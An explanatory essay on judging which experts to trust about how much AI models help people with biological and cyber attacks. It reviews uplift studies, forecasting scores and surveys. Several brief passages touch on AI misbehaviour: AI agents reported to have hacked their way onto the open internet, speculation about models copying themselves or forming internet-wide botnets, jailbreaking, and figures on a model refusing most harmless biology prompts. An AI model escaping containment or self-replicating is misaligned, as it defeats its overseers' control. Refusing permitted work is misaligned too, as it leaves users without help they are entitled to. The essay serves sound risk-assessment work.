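# Deciding whose judgment to trust when biosecurity and security experts disagree about AI uplift

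## What the experts disagree about and which kinds of expertise bear on it

In AI safety, *uplift* is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it, usually with only the internet. Most of the debate is about biological attacks and cyberattacks aided by large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Virologists, penetration testers (people hired by an organisation to break into its networks), security officials, AI researchers and forecasters disagree widely about how much uplift LLMs give.

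AI companies and governments have to choose safeguards while experts still disagree. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Models have since become much stronger. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed since it began testing. By June, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February. But caution can also block harmless requests. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of harmless biology prompts until early November, when the figure rose to 57%.

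### Why uplift is hard to observe

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where H is how well people do a task with search engines and other ordinary tools, and HAI is how well they do it when they also have the AI system. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people could not do the task at all without the AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag in its own right. The baseline matters a lot because an LLM that repeats dangerous information from the first page of search results may look alarming and still give no uplift.

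Researchers can't directly test whether an LLM would let someone with no laboratory training produce a dangerous virus, because running the experiment or publishing its results could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They use harmless substitute tasks instead, and the results differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLM access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4.) But a laboratory trial of 153 novices by the organisation Active Site found no significant uplift on its main measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, compares more studies and shows the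 same spread. Several found no significant effect, and one found a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

Some of this disagreement arises because experts use "uplift" to mean different things. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift" for cases where an AI system enables an untrained person to competently perform a complex technical task. That competence includes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An expert who means higher test scores and one who means better laboratory skill can both be right when they disagree about whether the same model provides uplift.

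Cyber uplift looks easier to study, since an organisation can authorise an attack on a test network and real attackers leave traces. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical networks. They paired participants mainly by penetration-testing experience and let one person in each pair use an LLM. Thirteen of the 20 people with the LLM reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The same LLM working alone never got in, so the gain came from the combination. This is good evidence that LLMs help people with some testing experience, but weaker evidence about complete beginners and about criminals, who have to avoid getting caught.

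In the same month Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, told a conference that the claim that AI makes attackers better was "marketing nonsense", as Coker (2026) reported in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. She described malware that does not run, phishing emails with blank bodies and AI-written exploit code so noisy that defenders easily spot it. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). Larson accepts that AI has increased speed and scale, so she and the agencies disagree about sophistication. Proofpoint's data are limited on that question because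 they are more likely to miss skilled use of AI, which is harder to catch, and to recognise as AI, than clumsy use.

Counting attacks does not show how much uplift AI provides. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks with stated or suspected AI use in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November, but cautions that these are counts of what people noticed and wrote up. The rise could reflect more AI-assisted attacks or more interest in reporting them. Measuring uplift would also require knowing what the same attackers would have managed without AI, which the counts do not show.

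### Splitting the question

"How much does AI raise the risk of misuse?" contains at least five questions:

1. Does the model give correct advice?
2. Can the user carry it out?
3. How many people would try?
4. Would defences stop them?
5. How much harm would follow?

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt works technically, times the chance that it gets past defences, times the harm from a success. Two experts who differ tenfold on the number of attempts and agree on everything else will therefore differ tenfold on expected harm. They may not notice that this is the source of their disagreement and argue about laboratory skills instead.

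When novices using LLMs fail at the bench, bad advice is especially easy to mistake for a lack of the tacit knowledge needed to follow good advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that the LLMs had frequently given incorrect advice. This changes what the trial implies for newer models, which may give better advice even though they won't improve a novice's manual skill.

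Uplift also depends on who the user is, so an average figure hides important differences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, organised groups can pool skills to turn information into working capacity, and insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have more capability, but a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

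How many people would try to make a biological weapon depends on motives, which tests of a model do not measure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) raises the possibility that perception, more than capability, will drive the bioweapons risk from AI. If so, a government might start a weapons programme because it believes AI has made one feasible, even if the model's advice is poor. Even a company that can read its users' conversations struggles to count attempts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, but that the company cautioned that intent was difficult to determine.

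Assessing defences and harm also requires other facts that studies of LLMs mostly leave out, such as whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, how fast a health system detects an outbreak, and how well a water utility has protected its network.

### Who can see what

People who claim authority in this debate usually base it on one of four kinds of expertise. *Hands-on experts* do the practical work, in the lab or on computer networks. *Policy experts* study threats, attackers and safeguards, whether or not they have done the technical work themselves. A third group knows AI systems well, and a fourth has a record of accurate forecasts. The best-known forecasters are *superforecasters*, generalists who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

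| Claim to authority | Direct access to | Little or no direct access to |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on experience | Whether advice is correct; whether a user could carry it out; in cyber, often how defences perform | How many people would try; the scale of harm |
| Policy expertise | Who might try and why; defences outside the model; likely harm | Whether technical advice is correct; whether a novice could follow it |
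| Familiarity with AI systems | What a model will say under skilled prompting; how well its safeguards hold; how fast models improve | Physical execution; attackers' motives; harm |
| Forecasting record | None of the five | All five, except through other people's evidence |

The table overstates what some experts know. Policy experts have few biological attacks to learn from, and some of the record is classified, so they have little evidence about how many people would try one. A virologist can say whether a protocol is right, but may misjudge how a beginner would cope with it, having last been a beginner decades ago. Many people also have more than one kind of expertise.

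Experts who know AI systems well have a sense, which other specialists lack, of how soon today's test results will be out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a team of AI security researchers who, in early 2025, extrapolated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted a rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. They were largely right, but they were forecasting a benchmark score, not how many more break-ins a higher score would produce.

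A forecasting record is an odd credential by comparison, because it doesn't show specialist knowledge of any part of the problem. The argument for counting it as expertise is that some people are measurably better at turning other people's evidence into probabilities, and that this skill carries over to subjects they have no training in.

Experts' views seem to depend partly on what their work lets them see. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. In Bettelheim and Owens's account, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial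 Intelligence*, recorded that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found more agreement there than in most conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is one person's impression of the biologists, and it has at least two possible explanations. The security practitioners may know things about attackers that the biologists don't, or they may not know how hard the laboratory work is.

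### Scoring a forecaster

To choose between such stories, we need some measure of who tends to be right, and that requires experts to state probabilities. Forecasts like "15% by the end of next year" can be collected into a record and compared with what happened, which isn't possible with "a serious risk" because no outcome would prove it wrong. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen.

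The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a virologist gives an event a 10% chance and a policy analyst gives it 40%. If it does not happen, the virologist scores 0.01 and the analyst 0.16. If it does, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Each gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

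The score on one question is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated virologist will get that 0.81 on one in ten such forecasts. Suppose instead that the virologist and the analyst each forecast the same ten events, three of which happen. The virologist gives every event a 30% chance, which is perfectly calibrated and earns an average score of 0.21, where lower is better. The analyst gives a 60% chance to four events, three of which happen, and 10% to the other six, none of which do. The analyst is slightly miscalibrated but averages 0.09, a far better score, because the analyst could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Anyone rewarding a good record should therefore judge overall accuracy, with calibration as one part of it.

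### Three ways to use the experts

One rule is to average everyone's forecasts. The virologist's and the analyst's forecasts average to 25%, which scores 0.0625 if the event does not happen and 0.5625 if it does. Either way, that is better than the mean of their two separate scores by 0.0225. With squared errors, whenever people disagree, their average forecast scores better than they do individually on average. It can still score worse than the best member of the group, so the case for any other rule depends on being able to identify the better judges in advance.

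Another approach is to defer to the most relevant specialty. Virologists would judge whether a novice could follow the AI's advice, and threat analysts would estimate how many people would try. This assumes that people who work closely with the evidence are also good at estimating probabilities from it.

The remaining rule is to weight people by their past calibration or, more broadly, their past accuracy. Cooke's model, the best-known version, sets the weights using seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The assumption is that people who are accurate on those questions will also be accurate on the ones that matter.

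One rule for choosing and weighting experts gives better guidance than another if its combined forecasts score better on questions that weren't used to choose the experts or set the weights. Those questions should resemble the ones decision-makers face, and there should be enough of them to rule out luck as the explanation for the difference. This test can't be applied in practice to the worst outcomes, because they are too rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. If one person says 1%, another says 3%, and the true chance is 3%, the person who said 1% will still get the better score 97 times out of 100, because that is how often no such epidemic will happen. Evidence about the rules therefore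 has to come from nearer and more frequent events, such as benchmark results, laboratory trials and reported incidents. It applies to catastrophes only to the extent that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

The direction of the errors also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in uplift studies a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. On that view, a rule with a slightly better Brier score could still be the worse guide to safeguards if its few large errors came from giving low probabilities to real dangers.

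## Arguments and testimony about whose experience counts

An official choosing safeguards usually cannot check a virologist's virology or a penetration tester's hacking. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone in that position can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. He thought it was sometimes possible, and listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use:

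1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials;
4. signs of interest or bias;
5. the experts' track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who can seldom check the technical premises. Goldman suggests comparing how the experts handle objections, since one who answers them all probably knows more than one who leaves some unanswered. He adds that quick, polished answers prove little, because coaching can produce them. Even this indirect comparison is unreliable in biosecurity, where a virologist who thinks a dangerous procedure is easy may refuse to explain why in public and will then look like the weaker debater.

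Agreement from other experts is worth more when they reached their views separately. Suppose officials start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model lets novices carry out some hazardous procedure. A biologist says that it does, and this biologist is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. Then a second biologist agrees. On Goldman's analysis, the officials should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

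P(second agrees | first says so, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first says so, and it is false)

If the second biologist ran separate tests and is just as reliable, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second simply repeats the first, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. It also stays at 43% if the second follows the first only 40% of the time, as long as that figure is the same whether the claim is true or false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide, but argues that dependent opinions can add something. This objection has some merit, since a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow.

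Experts on AI and biology depend on each other a good deal. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) lists four early studies of whether LLMs help people plan biological attacks. The firm Gryphon Scientific took part in three of them, and none of those three found more than minor uplift. Someone who treats them as three independent findings is partly counting the same firm's methods three times. Credentials have a similar weakness, because they mostly show that established experts agreed with the holder about the field's fundamentals.

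An outsider can discover experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. In the uplift debate, though, both sides have something at stake. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, would matter less if those risks were small. Several of Peppin's coauthors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell AI models and would bear some of the cost of restrictions. These interests are a reason to read both sides more carefully, but not to favour either.

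Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in a hundred years, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see whether there is one. This works only for claims that can be checked at a definite time, which excludes "tacit knowledge is still a serious barrier."

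### When experience improves judgement

When an expert has no track record, a layperson can still ask whether their work has given them a chance to become a good judge. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

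Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had real cues to learn from and soon found out whether they were right. Stock pickers have plenty of practice, but any reliable public cue to a share's future price would already have moved the price.

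Confidence is not a good reason to trust a judgment when these conditions are missing. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel just as sure.

Kahneman and Klein also argue that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. It is therefore better to ask which of their judgements virologists have had a chance to check against real outcomes and correct. Whether they are experts on AI uplift is too broad a question.

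Bench scientists often find out within days or weeks whether an experiment worked, so their judgment about why a procedure fails deserves respect. But the novices they meet are mostly students who chose the subject and can ask for help. Few bench scientists have watched an untrained person work alone from written or AI-generated advice, and fewer have watched enough such people to learn who succeeds.

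Penetration testers get faster feedback. They see whether an exploit works, and over many jobs they learn how real organisations defend themselves. But they work with the client's permission, so they learn little about how criminals choose victims, turn access into money and stay out of prison. Threat analysts see more of this, mainly in cases where attackers left traces.

Policy experts on biological attacks get almost no feedback. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The feedback experts do get may also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and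 so made his hunches come true. A threat analyst's warning may instead lead to precautions that prevent the attack, so the analyst never finds out whether the warning was right.

People who work closely with AI systems see a model's response within seconds and the next model's scores within months. But their environment keeps changing, so a rule of thumb about one model's weaknesses may fail on its successor. Tournaments give forecasters the most deliberate feedback of anyone, but only on questions that resolve. Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasting, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible.

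These conditions apply to intuition, but an expert can also reason explicitly from records or measurements. A historian of weapons programmes who has never had a forecast scored may still know why one programme failed. Simple formulas can also beat intuition where cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. But building such a formula takes many similar cases with known outcomes, which benchmark scores might provide but biological attacks can't.

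### People who do the work and people who can discuss it

Practitioners often dismiss policy experts for never having done the work. In *Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans offer a more careful way to assess that complaint. They distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to add to a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss it well with the people in it. Collins, who was not a physicist, acquired the second kind by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists, and could argue with them about noise in their detectors.

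Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise can become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone, and can make technical judgements equally well. They looked for the limit of this idea by testing whether blind people, who have spent their lives talking with the sighted, could pass as sighted in conversation. To their surprise, they found no limit. They concede that the general claim is hard to prove, because few people have had full exposure to a field's talk and none to its practice.

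If Collins and Evans are right, a policy expert who has never worked in a laboratory could judge a laboratory claim as well as a virologist can. But reading the literature would not be enough, because this kind of fluency comes from long immersion in practitioners' conversation. Collins and Evans suspect that it fades without continued contact. They also warn against using the label "interactional expertise" to justify opinions on technical matters unless someone has independently established that the person has it. A reasonable way to check a policy expert is therefore to ask virologists, or people who break into computer systems, whether the expert can follow and challenge them in detail.

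Collins and Evans hold that scientists have nothing special to offer outside their own specialism, and that people just outside a research community often feel more certain about its results than those inside, because they hear a simplified version. A confident statement about viruses from a biologist who works on something else should therefore carry little extra weight. People without credentials may also have relevant experience. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, local sheep farmers knew more than government scientists about how sheep and rainwater behave there, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Similarly, technicians who run teaching laboratories may know more than a famous virologist about how beginners fail.

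Collins and Evans also say that "practice cannot be learned from conversation, only an understanding of practice". If so, an LLM can tell a novice what to practise and why the last attempt failed, but the novice still has to learn the skill at the bench. How much that matters depends on how hard the skill is to learn.

### Whether tacit knowledge keeps novices out

People with laboratory experience disagree about how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. In October 2026, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory work between them argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) that it is a weak one. They object to using one term for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. By their estimates, basic manual techniques take days to learn under supervision and weeks without it, learning to run a documented procedure in order and on time takes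 weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills.

They cite, as evidence that ordinary people can acquire those skills, the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These figures show that the skills are common. They are much weaker evidence about unaided beginners, because most degree students had teachers and working equipment, and because nobody counts the people who tried at home and gave up. Bench scientists are better placed to judge the claim about the simplest route, since they know what a procedure demands, but they can't safely explain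 that claim to an outsider.

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured. In a second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skill depends on muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from mentors and not from reading. SecureBio's argument also addresses whether the user could carry out good advice, but gives the opposite impression.

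The two sides may be thinking of different tasks. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces her as a key voice on tacit knowledge. She studies how states and terrorist groups have tried to acquire biological weapons. A standard example in that field is the Soviet anthrax and smallpox programme, in which the institute that designed the weapons gave production plants extensive protocols and samples, but the plants could not use them effectively without the matching know-how. Producing a weapon at industrial scale is much harder than growing a small amount of a pathogen, however, so the Soviet case is weak evidence about the simplest route that worries SecureBio.

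Much of the reassurance in Olvera's first essay depends on how many people would attempt a biological attack, not on the laboratory skill it would require. The essay argues that biological weapons are hard to aim and time, so someone with a practical goal will usually prefer a bomb or a gun, and that AI is making bombs and cyberattacks easier too. This may well be right, and the near absence of fatal biological attacks supports it. But decades of laboratory work don't give anyone special insight into attackers' motives, and the argument is weakest for the rare person who wants to kill indiscriminately.

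Neither side's position on tacit knowledge settles how much uplift AI gives, and Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect to a later article. If beginners can easily learn the basic skills from videos and practice, AI can add little there, even though the danger is high. If nobody can learn those skills from words, AI also adds little, and the danger is lower. An LLM can help most with troubleshooting, a skill that takes a person years to learn but that a good adviser could partly supply. SecureBio's scientists and Olvera's interviewees could agree on that and still disagree about how safe the world was before LLMs.

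### What security practitioners disagree about

Security practitioners can argue from more recent events. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked their way onto the open internet, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) presented the views of professionals who considered the threat manageable. These professionals were answering different questions, although they all sound like sceptics.

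Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour. Experience in defending networks is a good basis for this claim, but a forecast also depends on whether companies will take these steps.

Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "a zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that essentially exist only in data centres. His claim is about an AI system acting by itself, so it does not answer any of the five questions about misuse by people. It also does not cover weaker models that anyone can download.

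Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but rejected the argument from "AI can hack everything" to "AI will kill us all". His objection is mainly about the scale of harm, which experience with intrusions only partly helps someone judge. A hacker may know that getting into a company's email doesn't give them control of its factory, but knows less about how a society would cope if many such systems failed at once.

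Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. These objections about technical success and defences are unusually useful to a layperson, who can see whether an argument is missing a step without knowing how to fill it. They show that Amodei had not supported the warning, but not that it is false, and he may have seen unreleased models that Martin has not. When the warning's deadline passes in about September 2027, anyone will be able to see whether such a botnet has appeared, although people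 could still disagree about whether one was "capable of" taking over the internet.

Casey Ellis, who founded the crowdsourced security company Bugcrowd, is closer to expecting a sharp change. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis (2026) says that attackers already use AI and that cheap, industrialised exploitation of software flaws is "somewhat inevitable" but has not happened yet. He says that finding a flaw and exploiting it are "very different crafts", so a surge in discovered flaws need not bring a matching surge in break-ins. This difference affects whether a user could turn a model's output into an attack, and Ellis is well placed to judge that because he has spent his career among hackers.

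Ellis worries mainly about defences. He thinks AI could rewrite much of today's software within 18 months, but that nobody could put the new code into use that fast. Hartman was talking about companies that run AI agents, and those companies can change their controls fairly quickly. Ellis has in mind everyone who runs old software, including organisations that take years to replace it. Both could be right about this, but they still differ over how soon criminals will industrialise. That depends on the criminals' choices, and Ellis gives no date against which to check his prediction.

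### Two policy reports about different tools

In 2025, reports from two respected American institutions seemed to contradict each other about AI and biological risk. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* concluded that AI tools could help design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concluded that LLMs could already guide people through technical steps in making a known pathogen, and that the need for tacit knowledge was a poor reason to dismiss the risk.

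Part of the contrast comes from the kind of AI they studied. The Academies committee concentrated on biological design tools, which scientists use to predict or design molecules. The RAND researchers studied chatbots, which answer questions from anyone. An AI system that can't invent a virus can still be good at helping someone copy an existing one. So the committee was mainly judging what specialised tools can correctly produce when skilled people use them. The RAND researchers were judging whether general models give correct advice and whether less skilled people could follow it. Neither conclusion covers how many people would try.

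Experts had been talking past each other in this way for some time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed biosecurity experts in ChatGPT's early days for *Anonymous answers*. One called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat, but had changed priorities because design tools might defeat DNA order screening. Another feared that LLMs would help lone actors find instructions as the internet had, "only on steroids". If a survey asked whether AI raises biological risk, both could say yes, although they would spend a safeguards budget on different things.

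Peppin and colleagues reviewed the two kinds of tool separately and concluded that, on the available evidence, neither posed an immediate risk. Their evidence on chatbots came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. They also noted that getting information is only an early stage of an attack, which does not depend on the models they studied.

People who combine several kinds of expertise also disagree with one another. Kaelber (2026) uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, he rejects both the prediction that AI will invent a civilisation-ending virus and the dismissiveness of Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, whom he describes as AI experts with experience in synthetic virus design. He thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent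 wholly new ones or remove the need for physical supplies. He also thinks restricting general models would probably do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the tools that matter most for biological design are not chatbots.

He also explains how design tools could change who can do the work. In 2022, he writes, the best methods for designing proteins that bind to a target succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so one person working for a year could not get far. By 2025 about half the designs could work, and a small team could make progress cheaply. The larger change is in how many people and how much money the work takes, which someone who looked only at whether the best designs had improved would miss.

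### Why testimony is better on obstacles than on frequencies

Kaelber's account of success rates and Ellis's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws show what practitioners do well. They can explain how something works or point to an obstacle that outsiders have overlooked, and other practitioners can check what they say. One counterexample can also refute a claim that something is impossible. The RAND researchers cited Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. He built a large bomb without formal training, and they argued that his chemistry was harder than routine laboratory work with animal viruses.

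But Breivik's case doesn't show how often untrained people succeed, because he became known by succeeding. Someone arguing the opposite could cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had money and trained scientists but failed to kill anyone with biological weapons. Estimating a success rate would require knowing how many people tried, including those who quietly gave up.

Two experts in Olvera's first essay gave very different estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students in biology. He narrowed them to those with the right skills and equipment, then to the roughly one third of that group who he thought could work out the method from published sources, and reached 6,000 to 10,000 people. Including the private sector would multiply that by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague of the Archimedes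 Network began with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including those in industry, and ended with 40 to 70.

Montague assumed that one person in 10 knows how to complete a difficult late step, that one laboratory in 10 has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 has unsupervised access for long enough to finish unnoticed. Together, these assumptions leave one in 10,000. Without the assumption about supervision, his figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, which is close to Sharkey's academic estimate. According to Olvera, the two disagreed about how difficult the late step was and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

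Both men list sensible obstacles, and leaving out supervision would make a risk assessment worse, but the fractions are less reliable. If each of Montague's three fractions could be three times too high or too low, his answer could be 27 times too high or too low, anywhere from about two people to about 1,900. Laboratory experience doesn't give a good estimate of the most influential fraction, because a scientist knows the habits of only a few of the thousands of laboratories. A survey of who has access after hours, and whether anyone checks, would be a better source than either man's judgement.

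## Surveys that compare domain experts with forecasters

Matt Sharkey's and Michael Montague's estimates don't show whose view most specialists would share. A survey can put the same question to dozens of specialists and to forecasters. An official has to choose between the two groups only if their answers differ, and then needs other evidence to do so.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. It was then the largest study of expert views on how LLMs might help people use biological weapons. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, biosecurity researchers at think tanks, and people who had attended major workshops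 on AI and biosecurity. More than three quarters had doctorates.

Each participant estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 had shown that LLMs had some worrying capability. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% at baseline. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, that increase would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths in 2028. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

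Participants also considered a scenario in which AI let half of non-experts synthesise a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's safety rules) and the law made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The safeguards also included a requirement to keep frontier models proprietary, so the lower estimate may not hold for powerful models that anyone can download.

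These figures are little help to an official deciding whether to trust laboratory experience or policy expertise. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only, but the institute's summary gives one median for all of them. Separate medians would be unstable anyway. The median of eight answers lies midway between the fourth and fifth, so recruiting two different biologists could move it a long way. The 27 people with both kinds of expertise, who make up most of the sample, would not fit in either group.

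A 2015 Delphi study of 59 experts on bioweapons does suggest that specialty matters. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous replies. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reported that participants trained in biological science often thought bioweapons use less likely than the others did. This fits Melissa Hopkins's impression of the biologists she talks to, but the study predates LLMs. It also doesn't show whether the biologists knew more than the others about the difficulty of the work or less about the people who might attempt it.

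### The Virology Capabilities Test and the missed date

The participants' forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong, as results on the VCT show. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions for the test, based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, about two thirds of them with an image.

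Virologists averaged only 22.1% on the VCT, even though SecureBio gave each of them questions from their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The human scores are low because each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, which a single virologist often misses. The test therefore shows that an LLM can give the advice a small panel of specialists would agree on, but not whether a beginner could act on it. AI developers still use the VCT, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

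In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, a higher standard than the average virologist's performance. Most participants said after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second of the survey's thresholds, for long written answers to questions about creating biological threats.

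Participants could not have looked the answer up, because the results surprised even SecureBio. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but nobody knew this until SecureBio tested it later. Finding out sooner would have required trying the models on real laboratory problems, and virologists seem to have done little of that. When SecureBio asked some of the people who had helped build the test whether they used LLMs in their work, all of them said no. Almost all of them also said that a model that matched their own ability would make them much more productive.

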